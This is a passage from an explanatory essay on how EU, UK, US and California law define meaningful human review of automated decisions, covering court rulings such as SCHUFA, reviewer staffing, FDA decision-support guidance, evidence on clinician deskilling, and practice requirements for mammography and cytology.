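Two companies can also split a decision, so that one calculates a score and the other decides. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions.

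The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that if only the bank were treated as making a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how the score worked, and not from SCHUFA, which did. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected.

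This means a nominal reviewer gives the bank much less legal protection. But it can be hard to tell whether a decision "draws strongly" on a score, because even a competent loan officer will usually agree with an accurate one. A better sign of real review would be whether her decisions change when the file contains something the score left out, such as the electrician's contracts.

The ruling also creates a staffing problem. If the credit agency makes the decision, the duty to provide human intervention seems to fall on it. Its staff know how the score works, but they don't have the loan file or experience in lending, whereas the bank's officers have both but don't know how the score works. A competent review may need someone from each company, and Article 22 contains no rule on how they should share the work.

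### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at the reviewers. On 4 April 2023 it issued three rulings on ride-hailing platforms, two of them about Uber. In one of these, software had flagged drivers for suspected fraud and Uber had deactivated their accounts. Uber replied that people had made these decisions. Members of a specialist risk team in Kraków investigated the flags, and two of them had to agree before a driver lost access.

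In 2021 a lower court had accepted this as human involvement. The appeal court disagreed. It found that Uber had not shown that its employees' contribution was "much more than a purely symbolic act", and noted that Uber had not explained the employees' qualifications or knowledge.

The judges thus treated reviewers' competence as something the company must prove, a requirement that neither Article 22 nor the AI Act states as clearly. Uber's use of a second reviewer did not change their conclusion. As with the AI Act's two-person check, a second person adds little if both defer to the same signal.

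One national ruling is limited evidence. The court did not define which qualifications would have been sufficient, and Uber might have won with better evidence about the same team. Drivers also had to go to court and then appeal before anyone examined the reviewers' competence, which most people who lose an account or a loan won't do.

### The UK writes the test into statute

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The main provisions of section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which made this change, came into force on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

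The UK adopted the substance of WP251 in its definition but loosened the rules that depend on it. An organisation may now automate most significant decisions without needing one of the three exceptions. It must inform people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Strict conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO's description of the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

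Section 80 sets a weaker test for the intelligence services, which omits the word "meaningful". Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no "opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so even an opportunity that nobody uses keeps a decision out of that category. For the ordinary test, Article 22D lets ministers, with Parliament's approval, specify cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement. A government could use this power to require a minimum standard of review, or to declare that a quick sign-off is sufficient.

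The most detailed British account of what the reviewer must be able to do is in the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), one of its chapters, sets out criteria that it describes as non-exhaustive. The person should:

- review the decision early enough for the review to make a difference
- have real influence over the result
- hold the power to change it, and be free to use that power
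- be "suitably trained and qualified" to understand how the system works, what its results mean and where it can go wrong
- weigh the information that the decision rests on

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person before it takes effect, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part. Spot checks aren't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement, and designing the system doesn't count as involvement.

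The training criterion, like Article 14 of the AI Act, covers knowledge of the system but not of lending. The guidance also does not specify a competence test or refresher training. It is still a draft; the ICO closed its consultation on 29 May 2026, and the final version is expected later in 2026, according to *AI and recruitment*, an article by the London law firm Edwin Coe. A statutory code of practice is due to follow under regulations that took effect on 12 May, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026).

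### What the ICO found at employers

The ICO also examined how employers use automated recruitment tools. Most employers said the tools only supported decisions made by their hiring managers, but *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the resulting report, concludes that in practice employers were using them to make solely automated decisions.

A typical hiring tool gives each candidate a red, amber or green score. In one of the ICO's case studies, a manager was trained to review every candidate. She studies the green ones, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked on each one. Two people who apply for the same job can therefore have different legal rights, depending on how long the manager spent on their answers.

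This case shows that a competent reviewer can still lack time. Nothing suggests that the manager was unable to judge the red candidates. She had been trained to review them and had access to their answers, but there were too many applications, and she used the colours to decide where to save effort. More training would probably not have changed what she did.

Because the employers believed that their decisions had meaningful human involvement, they had no reason to offer the safeguards for automated decisions. A rejected candidate could therefore end up with neither a proper review nor a right to request one. The ICO now expects employers either to review every candidate properly or to accept that they are automating decisions and provide the safeguards.

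The best argument for the British reform is that an organisation that wants the savings from automation no longer has to pretend that a person decided. Because most automation is now legal, the organisation can be open about it and concentrate its reviewers on people who object. The argument is weaker for sensitive data, where the strict conditions still apply and organisations still have a reason to pretend. It also assumes that organisations won't pretend in order to avoid the safeguards. Even organisations that don't mean to deceive may misdescribe their process, as the employers the ICO reported on did without any obvious intent to deceive. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

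### California's definition

California's privacy regulator took a similar approach in rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act. The rules came into force on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on using automated technology for significant decisions. That part covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement.

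The rules define that involvement as requiring the reviewer to know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision, to review and analyse the output together with any other relevant information, and to have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

California's list is shorter than the ICO's, but its first requirement is arguably better. A reviewer needs some knowledge of lending to know how to use a score to make a lending decision, but not to understand a system's logic and limitations. California's rules are also binding, while the ICO's criteria are still draft guidance. Neither regime requires a qualification, a test or recent practice.

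California nevertheless kept the incentive for token review. An early draft also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, which would have resembled the result in *SCHUFA*. The regulator removed that provision after businesses objected to the breadth of the rules. A company can now avoid the rules entirely by appointing a reviewer who meets the definition, so their effect depends on whether anyone checks that the reviewer does. The electrician would also gain less than the mention of lending suggests, because the Act largely exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers.

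The three regimes differ most when no competent reviewer is available. In the EU, an organisation can automate the decision only under one of the exceptions, and if it relies on a contract or on consent, it still needs somebody capable of handling objections. In the UK, it can automate most decisions but must also have a person ready to intervene on request. California generally lets people opt out of the automated process, unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. For some decisions on hiring, admissions, pay and the allocation of work, the business has to offer neither if the technology works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

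### The EU's proposal to amend Article 22

The EU may move closer to the British position. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 through its Digital Omnibus on data rules. This bill is separate from the AI Omnibus, which became law in July 2026. It would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. The three exceptions would remain, but an organisation could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

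This last change matters most for reviewers. Under the present text, the electrician can argue that automation isn't necessary, since banks employed loan officers for generations. The amendment would remove that argument and one reason to keep a loan officer in the process. Article 22(3) would still entitle the electrician to human intervention after the automated decision.

The proposal has not become law. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, which reproduces the official text, lists Article 22 as still in force in the EU.

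### An experiment with lenders and recruiters

All these tests are based on the assumption that involving a person with authority, information and some skill will protect the people affected. In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested part of this assumption in an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

Gaudeul and colleagues first recruited 528 people from the general population to play the applicants. Each had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible, as a stand-in for job performance. Each also received money that tripled in value and decided how much to send back to the lender, as a stand-in for repaying a loan. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, while the "fair" models left out gender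 and nationality.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how a chosen applicant had performed. 460 professionals decided alone, 474 had recommendations from a fair model and 477 had recommendations from a generic one. The researchers told the professionals which model they had, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade.

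The professionals didn't follow the systems closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the recommendations did change whom they chose. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model. With the generic model, which strongly favoured men, it turned into discrimination against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce bias by nationality.

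Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias, because the professionals overrode the systems so often. They overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either model.

These people worked in the relevant profession, saw all the data that the model used, and had full authority to depart from the recommendation, which they often did. Under WP251 their involvement would very probably count as meaningful, so the decisions would fall outside Article 22 even though the discriminatory recommendations still affected the outcome.

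The experiment also shows that reviewers need a definition of "error" before they can competently detect one. The generic lending model was about 92% accurate on the researchers' data, compared with 85% for the fair one, so a reviewer who looked only for bad predictions would have had reason to prefer the model that discriminated. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for guidance on when to override a system and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

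Adding up numbers is very different from a real job, and a forced choice between two strangers leaves out much of what a loan officer knows about a real applicant. The accuracy figures may also be too high, because the researchers did not test the models on separate data. But the finding that individual review let a biased pattern through doesn't depend on those figures. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO also expects employers to check their tools for bias every month, and the finding supports this. These checks are a different job from reviewing files and need someone with statistical training.

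### How many reviewers 10,000 decisions need

Suppose a large lender's model makes 10,000 decisions a day, and a proper review takes six minutes. A reviewer who works seven hours a day and does nothing else can complete 70 reviews, so the lender needs about 143 reviewers on duty to review every decision. If each reviewer works 220 of the year's 260 weekdays, the lender has to employ about 169.

At 30 seconds per decision, the work takes 83 hours, and 12 reviewers can do it by each handling 840 files a day. The lender needs 131 fewer people on duty, and the time stamps may be the only sign of the faster reviews in its records. Nobody can read three contracts in 30 seconds, but WP251, the UK Act and the Californian rules set no minimum time for a review. Such speeds are plausible, given reports that doctors at American health insurers spent seconds on a claim.

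A more defensible way for the lender to save time would be to automate approvals openly and have people review only the refusals. If the model approves 7,000 applications and refuses 3,000, reviewing the refusals at six minutes each would take 300 hours, or 43 reviewers. Applicants rarely object to being approved, but some approvals will also be mistakes, and these will harm people who can't afford the repayments.

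Reviewing only contested decisions would reduce the number further. If one in ten refused applicants objects, there are 300 cases a day. At 15 minutes each, which includes time to read what the applicant has sent in, these would take 75 hours and require 11 reviewers, almost as many as a 30-second look at every decision would require.

Whether the quick look or the longer review corrects more mistakes depends on how often wrongly refused applicants object. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of the 3,000 refusals are wrong, that a 30-second look catches 10% of these, and that a 15-minute review with the applicant's evidence catches 80%. A quick look at every refusal then corrects 15 mistakes. If wrongly refused applicants object at the same 10% rate as everyone else, 15 of them reach a reviewer and 12 get a correction. If 30% of them object, 45 reach a reviewer and 36 get a correction. The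 two methods correct the same number of mistakes when 12.5% of wrongly refused applicants object.

Even if 30% of refused applicants objected, 114 wrong refusals a day would stand. If reviewers instead spent six minutes on every refusal and caught 60% of the errors, 60 would stand, but this would take four times as many reviewers. Neither option is obviously right. Reviewing only the refusals that applicants contest needs fewer reviewers, but it puts the burden on applicants, and those with the least time or confidence are probably the least likely to object.

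Applicants also have to know what to object to. The electrician can't tell from a refusal letter that the model counted uneven income as a risk. But in February 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data. A lender could also put the main reasons in every refusal letter and invite applicants to send evidence. More people with good grounds would then object, and the lender would need almost four more reviewers for every extra 100 objections a day.

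## Medical device rules: the clinician as the safeguard

A lender can remove a decision from the scope of Article 22 by adding a human reviewer. American device law lets software companies avoid regulation in a similar way. A program that advises doctors may avoid being regulated as a medical device if a doctor can check the reasoning behind its advice. The law relies on doctors being able to do this, but nobody tests whether they can.

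Medical device law regulates products and leaves other bodies to regulate professionals. The manufacturer declares what a product is for and who should use it, and the regulator judges whether it is safe when used by that "intended user". Since 1976, US law has required the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to assess a device with respect to "the persons for whose use the device is represented or intended". A program that marks suspicious spots on scans can therefore be safe enough for radiologists to use but not for family doctors.

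The manufacturer may test the program on a sample of radiologists, but the hospital that buys it employs different ones, who may be less skilled or have less time per scan. The FDA can restrict a device's use to people with particular training or experience if safe use requires it. But it can't exclude doctors solely because they lack specialist board certification, and it doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine. State licensing boards and hospitals have to judge whether an individual user is competent.

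### Software that escapes the device rules

Congress created the exclusion for decision-support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. It is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under the text in the U.S. Code, software of this kind is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
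- Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that the maker does not intend her to rely primarily on it.

The first condition keeps most AI for radiology under device law. The fourth concerns the reviewer, but it depends on the software's purpose. A program can qualify because its maker designed it to allow a proper review, even if most users never carry one out.

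The AI Act adds human review to its other requirements, whereas the American exclusion lets the possibility of review replace the regulator's own check. Depending on its risk, a device may need FDA clearance before sale, and its maker has to report serious injuries. Makers of excluded software don't have to do either. If the clinician can't judge the software's advice, it's possible that nobody outside the company has ever evaluated it.

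Congress left the FDA a way to bring excluded software back under device law. The agency must find that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences, publish its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must also consider whether professionals have a reasonable opportunity to review the basis of the software's advice. The process is slow, and it depends on the FDA learning about harm from products whose makers don't have to report it.

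### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA first issued final guidance on the four conditions on 28 September 2022, according to Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*. The agency read the exclusion narrowly. Software did not count as "supporting" a professional under the third condition if it gave a single specific recommendation, gave a risk score for a particular disease, or was for urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought some of these limits had no basis in the statute.

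The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency did so without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The most important change in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concerns software that gives only one recommendation. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The software is still legally a device, so the FDA could reverse this policy without an act of Congress.

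One of the FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Suppose a nurse practitioner in a rural clinic uses it for a patient who once had a severe reaction to a related drug, recorded only in an old letter. To catch the problem, the nurse has to read the letter and know that the two drugs are related. She can accept a single recommendation without comparing it to anything, whereas a list of three antibiotics would have required her to choose and might have led her to look for a reason to prefer one.

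The National Law Review points out that the FDA has not explained how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. This is awkward because the clinician is supposed to decide whether any other treatment suits the patient. If the software company has already decided, the clinician has less to review.

The FDA also moved urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth, reasoning that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Covington considers the FDA's overall approach to such software unchanged. At first, the January text still referred to the old position in one place, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight, and the FDA reissued the guidance with a correction on 29 January. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that the discussion of automation bias also moved to the fourth condition, and that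 the FDA now reads "medical information" more broadly. In September 2026 the FDA still listed the January version as final.

### How the guidance treats the reviewer

The fourth condition gives more weight to time than the AI Act or the GDPR does. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease can benefit from the new leniency, but one that predicts it for the next 24 hours can't. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also remains a device. However, the FDA considers only how urgent the decision is, not how busy the clinician is. A family doctor with ten minutes per patient may have weeks to decide on a treatment and still never have time to read the studies behind a recommendation.

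The FDA guidance also recommends that developers describe the data behind the algorithm, the results of validation studies, and any missing or unexpected data about the patient. In one example, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA treats it as a device because, although its intended users have enough time and training, they can't see which parts of the patient's record the program used or which factors influenced its recommendations.

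The guidance is much weaker on skill. A "health care professional" is anyone whom a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified to provide health care. The FDA's list includes practical nurses, clinical social workers and technologists as well as doctors. The developer chooses the intended user from this group. In several examples, the FDA writes that the user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies or guidelines behind the advice. Developers may sometimes need to run usability tests, but nobody has to show that users can recognise a bad recommendation.

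State licensing is a reasonable check that a doctor can review a program that matches a common illness to a well-known guideline, since training for a licence covers that sort of task. Testing every doctor again for each such program would be hard to justify. Licensing is a weaker check for a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs by their results in a database of studies. Reviewing that ranking takes statistical skill as well as clinical knowledge, and many good clinicians lack the statistical skill.

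### Europe designs for the user

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, also bases safety requirements on the intended user. Its Annex I requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of mistakes in use, taking into account users' technical knowledge, experience, education, training and working environment. The instructions must suit the same users and state any special training or qualifications they need.

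A manufacturer must therefore design for the users it is likely to have. If junior doctors will use a program at the end of a night shift, the manufacturer should design it for tired junior doctors. This is more realistic than assuming an ideal user, and it suits a regulator that can inspect a product but not every ward. But the regulation does little to make hospitals choose competent users, so national law has to do that. Germany, for example, lets only people with the necessary training, or the necessary knowledge and experience, operate medical devices professionally, though the hospital still has to work out what is necessary.

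Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act are due to apply from August 2028 to devices that contain AI and need approval from an independent assessment body. The hospital will be the deployer. In June 2025 the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board published joint guidance on how the Act overlaps with the Medical Device Regulation. The guidance treats the two laws as complementary and lets manufacturers combine the documentation for both. The usability work already required by Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation could presumably supply much of the evidence for Article 14.

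The European Commission's proposal of December 2025 to revise device law could undo much of this. It would move medical devices to Section B of the AI Act's list of regulated products, where very little of the Act applies directly. The Commission would instead take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes more detailed rules under device law. Those requirements include Article 14, so some version of it could return, but not Article 26, because it binds the deployer. Hospitals would then no longer have an explicit duty under the AI Act to appoint competent overseers for medical devices.

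Both Parliament and the Council must agree to the proposal before it becomes law. Its supporters have a good argument for merging manufacturers' duties, because manufacturers would otherwise have to prove similar things under two laws to assessment bodies that are already busy. But the argument doesn't apply to the hospital's duty to appoint competent people, because the Medical Device Regulation has no equivalent duty and removing this one wouldn't eliminate any duplication.

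### The Polish colonoscopy study

Device law in both places assumes that an intended user who is competent when a product arrives will stay competent while using it. The best-known evidence against this assumption comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

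In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to detect growths in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI was introduced, to give doctors time to get used to it.

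Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, working without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and whether they had alarm symptoms.

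On days with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, higher than the 22.4% on days without it but lower than before the AI arrived. The gap between the two is small enough to be due to chance, and the rate mostly counts adenomas rather than cancers. The study therefore doesn't show that AI still finds more cancers overall, although one expert quoted by the Science Media Centre took it to indicate that.

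### Why this doesn't prove that doctors lost skill

The trial randomly assigned which days used AI, but the main result compares two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told Science Media Centre España that the extra workload could have lowered detection by leaving doctors more tired or with less time.

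The patients may have changed as well. The study recorded no reason for referral for 37% of them, so the researchers could adjust only partly for differences in risk. They also had no data on how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the instrument, which would have helped distinguish a loss of skill from hurried work.

The fall was also uneven. Among the 14 male doctors, the detection rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Among the five female doctors, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. Those five performed only about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two thirds of the overall fall. The centres that started with the highest rates also fell the most. As Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The detection rate for advanced adenomas, the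 more dangerous kind, barely changed, although these are too rare to conclude much from this study.

Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who work with such systems become less motivated and less focused when they have to decide alone. Three months seems a short time to lose an ability built up over decades. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) also concludes that the study's design can't separate a loss of skill from changes in effort or in the mix of cases.

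The distinction matters a lot for policy, because more unaided practice might restore a lost skill but would do little for doctors who have too many patients. It makes no difference to a patient examined without AI, since a missed adenoma stays in the bowel whether or not the doctor could have found it.

The evidence on deskilling is mixed. A comment published alongside the study, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. A Japanese team studying the long-term effect of a similar AI system reported no decline in detection and no sign of deskilling, but agreed that only large, long studies could settle the question. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, told Scientific American that more studies are needed and that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

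Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials. A trial could assign some doctors to work with AI and others without it, test everyone unaided, and then swap the groups. This would also help regulators judge the devices. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 points, but if doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working alone, part of that gain reflects their decline.

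If skills do fade, better devices may make the problem worse. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation that chooses how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice. While the automated checker works, the organisation catches 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the weakest. But with the best checker, extra human skill adds so little that the organisation stops paying for routine practice. When that checker first fails, staff catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for staff who had the weakest checker.

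Retraining staff after a failure would come too late. If training takes four periods to have an effect and staff lose a tenth of their skill in each, the organisation has to start with about 37% more skill than it needs. These numbers come from assumptions, and nobody has measured the equivalents for colonoscopy. Device law gives hospitals no reason to measure them, since it doesn't require anyone to test how well doctors work without a device once they are used to it.

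### Screening for diabetic eye disease without an eye doctor

If there aren't enough specialists to review a device's output, a regulator can authorise a device that doesn't need their review. The FDA did this in April 2018 with IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. About half of Americans with diabetes were not seeing an eye doctor every year. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a clinician having to interpret the images.

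No reviewer would catch the system's mistakes, so the evidence had to cover how it performed on its own. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, tested the system at ten clinics. Abràmoff founded the company that makes it. The operators had no experience of photographing eyes and received four hours of training. The researchers compared the system's results with those of an expert reading centre, which had better images.

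Of the 819 patients whose results the researchers could fully analyse, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected 173 of them (87.4%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (89.5%). About 4% of the patients it cleared therefore had disease that it had missed, and about 27% of those it referred did not need the appointment. Missing the disease can delay treatment, though a patient who returns after 12 months has another chance to have it detected.

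The limits on use are much more specific than "a health care professional". The FDA authorised the system for one model of camera and for adults aged 22 or over who had not already been diagnosed with retinopathy of this severity. Patients with symptoms such as blurred vision, patients who have had certain eye treatments, and pregnant patients should see a specialist instead. The FDA also requires makers of such systems to train users to take good images and to test how the training affects users' performance. Device law rarely requires a test of whether users can do their part of the job, and it was possible here because that part is so narrow.

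A later trial suggests that the approach does help with scarcity. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) offered 164 young people with diabetes either an immediate test with the autonomous system or the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, compared with 22% in the second. A somewhat less accurate test may well find more disease if many more patients take it. But the system checks for only one disease, whereas an eye doctor might also have noticed glaucoma.

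Someone also has to be responsible when the AI misses a case. Since 2019, the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its misdiagnoses and carry insurance for them, and IDx-DR's maker has said that it does. The clinic remains responsible for using the system on suitable patients and for following up referrals. This seems fairer than blaming a family doctor for missing something in an image she was never trained to read. But a professional association's policy doesn't bind the courts, and a company's ability to keep its promise depends on its insurance.

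### Normal chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

The Lithuanian company Oxipit announced in 2022 that its ChestLink system had received a CE mark, which allows a device onto the EU market. When ChestLink finds no abnormality in a chest X-ray, it writes the final report itself. It sends all other X-rays to a radiologist. A hospital is meant to complete an audit of its old X-rays and a period of supervised use before it lets the system report alone.

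*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested the system on X-rays of 1,529 patients at hospitals in the Copenhagen area. Specialists in chest radiology judged 1,100 of them abnormal. The system flagged 1,090 of these, or 99.1%, whereas the hospitals' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3%. That comparison overstates the system's advantage, because a radiologist may reasonably leave an old or trivial finding out of a report. The gap was smaller for critical abnormalities, at 99.8% for the system and 93.5% for the reports.

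The system achieved this by being very cautious. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so it would have saved radiologists from reading about 8% of the total. It also wrongly cleared ten abnormal X-rays, so about one in 13 of its "normal" reports would have been wrong, though only one of the ten involved a critical finding. In a healthier population, such as people having routine check-ups, the saving would be larger and a smaller share of the reports would be wrong.

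Under the EU's 2013 radiation protection directive, every medical exposure to radiation must take place under the clinical responsibility of a practitioner, which includes evaluating the result. National law decides which health professionals can be practitioners. A hospital that lets CE-marked software write the final report on an X-ray therefore still needs a named person to take responsibility for it, even though no radiologist has read the image. Whether this is lawful may depend on whether a country's definition of "evaluating" covers a radiologist who approves the system, sets its limits and audits its reports.

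That radiologist would still need to be able to recognise a failing system, which requires checking many of its reports. If she checks 100 of its normal reports and finds no serious mistakes, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. To lower that limit to 0.3%, she would have to check about 1,000 without finding one. Autonomous reporting reduces the number of radiologists a hospital needs for normal X-rays, but the hospital still needs some who can read them well without the system.

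## Rules that count practice: mammograms, cervical smears, reactors and airliners

A radiologist who audits an autonomous system has to keep reading X-rays herself, or she will lose the skill the audit depends on. None of the laws discussed so far specifies how much reading is enough. A few US federal regulations, most of them older than modern AI, do set numerical requirements for doctors who read mammograms, technologists who screen cervical smears, reactor operators and airline pilots. The main requirement is a minimum amount of practice, except for the technologists, who have a daily limit on how many smears they screen and must take a yearly test.

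### 960 mammograms in two years

The FDA sets the mammography rules under a law that Congress passed in 1992. As of July 2026, *Quality standards* in eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires a doctor who wants to read mammograms alone to have a state medical licence, 60 hours of education in mammography, and either a specialist certificate or three months of formal training. She must also have read at least 240 examinations under direct supervision within six months. Under eCFR's definitions, direct supervision means that a qualified doctor reads the mammograms with her, reviews and discusses her diagnosis, confirms it, and signs the report before it enters the patient's records.

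To stay qualified, she has to read at least 960 examinations every 24 months and teach or complete 15 credits of continuing education every 36 months. She needs eight hours of training before she can read on her own images from a new type of mammography. Inspectors visit each clinic once a year, and the clinic has to show them the records.

A doctor who falls below 960 may not read alone until she has read another 240 examinations under supervision, or enough to bring her total up to 960, whichever is fewer. A doctor who has read 800 therefore needs 160 more, while one who has read 500 needs 240, even though that brings her total to only 740. The personnel rules contain no exception for a clinic that has nobody else to read its images.

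An inspector can check all this from a list of dates, which makes it much easier to verify than the "necessary competence" in the AI Act. But the count shows only that the doctor has had practice. Screening finds cancer in roughly five of every 1,000 women, so 960 screening examinations contain about five cancers. A doctor who missed two of them would have the same count as one who found all five. Clinics must follow up positive mammograms and review each doctor's results, but a missed cancer enters the review only if the clinic hears about it.

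The FDA knowingly used practice as a substitute for a test. When it proposed the final rules in the Federal Register (1996), it acknowledged that there was no national standard or continuing competency test for reading mammograms.

Examinations that more than one doctor has read also count, and readings count the same with or without software. A doctor could therefore reach 960 with an AI system marking every image for her, and an inspector would have no reason to object.

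### A hundred slides a day

In 1987 the Wall Street Journal reported on "Pap mills", laboratories where technologists rushed through far too many cervical smears. Congress passed a law on laboratory quality the following year, and the rules under it limit each person's workload.

Under the cytology standard in eCFR, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, even by working at two laboratories, and those 100 must take at least eight hours, an average of at least 4.8 minutes each. A technologist who spends four hours at the microscope may examine 50. The laboratory must not treat 100 as a target. Its technical supervisor must set a limit for each screener based on the screener's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. The loan officer with 200 files a day has no such limit, and her employer doesn't have to give her fewer files if she starts making mistakes.

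The right number is open to dispute. New York lets a screener examine up to 80 cervical slides a day, or six minutes each, and up to 96 for a screener with a good record. The New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes revisions that would apparently raise the general limit to 100 and abolish the special permission for those with good records.

The federal rules also require a second person to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that each laboratory's screeners judged negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The sample must include both randomly chosen cases and women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. Suppose a screener passes 20,000 slides as negative in a year and 100 of them are abnormal. A random 2,000 would include about ten of the 100, and the other 90 or so women would still get a wrong result. The sample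 is therefore mainly useful for measuring the screener's accuracy, but the measurement is rough. Six months of checks would find about five misses, and with so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the observed rate to more than double it.

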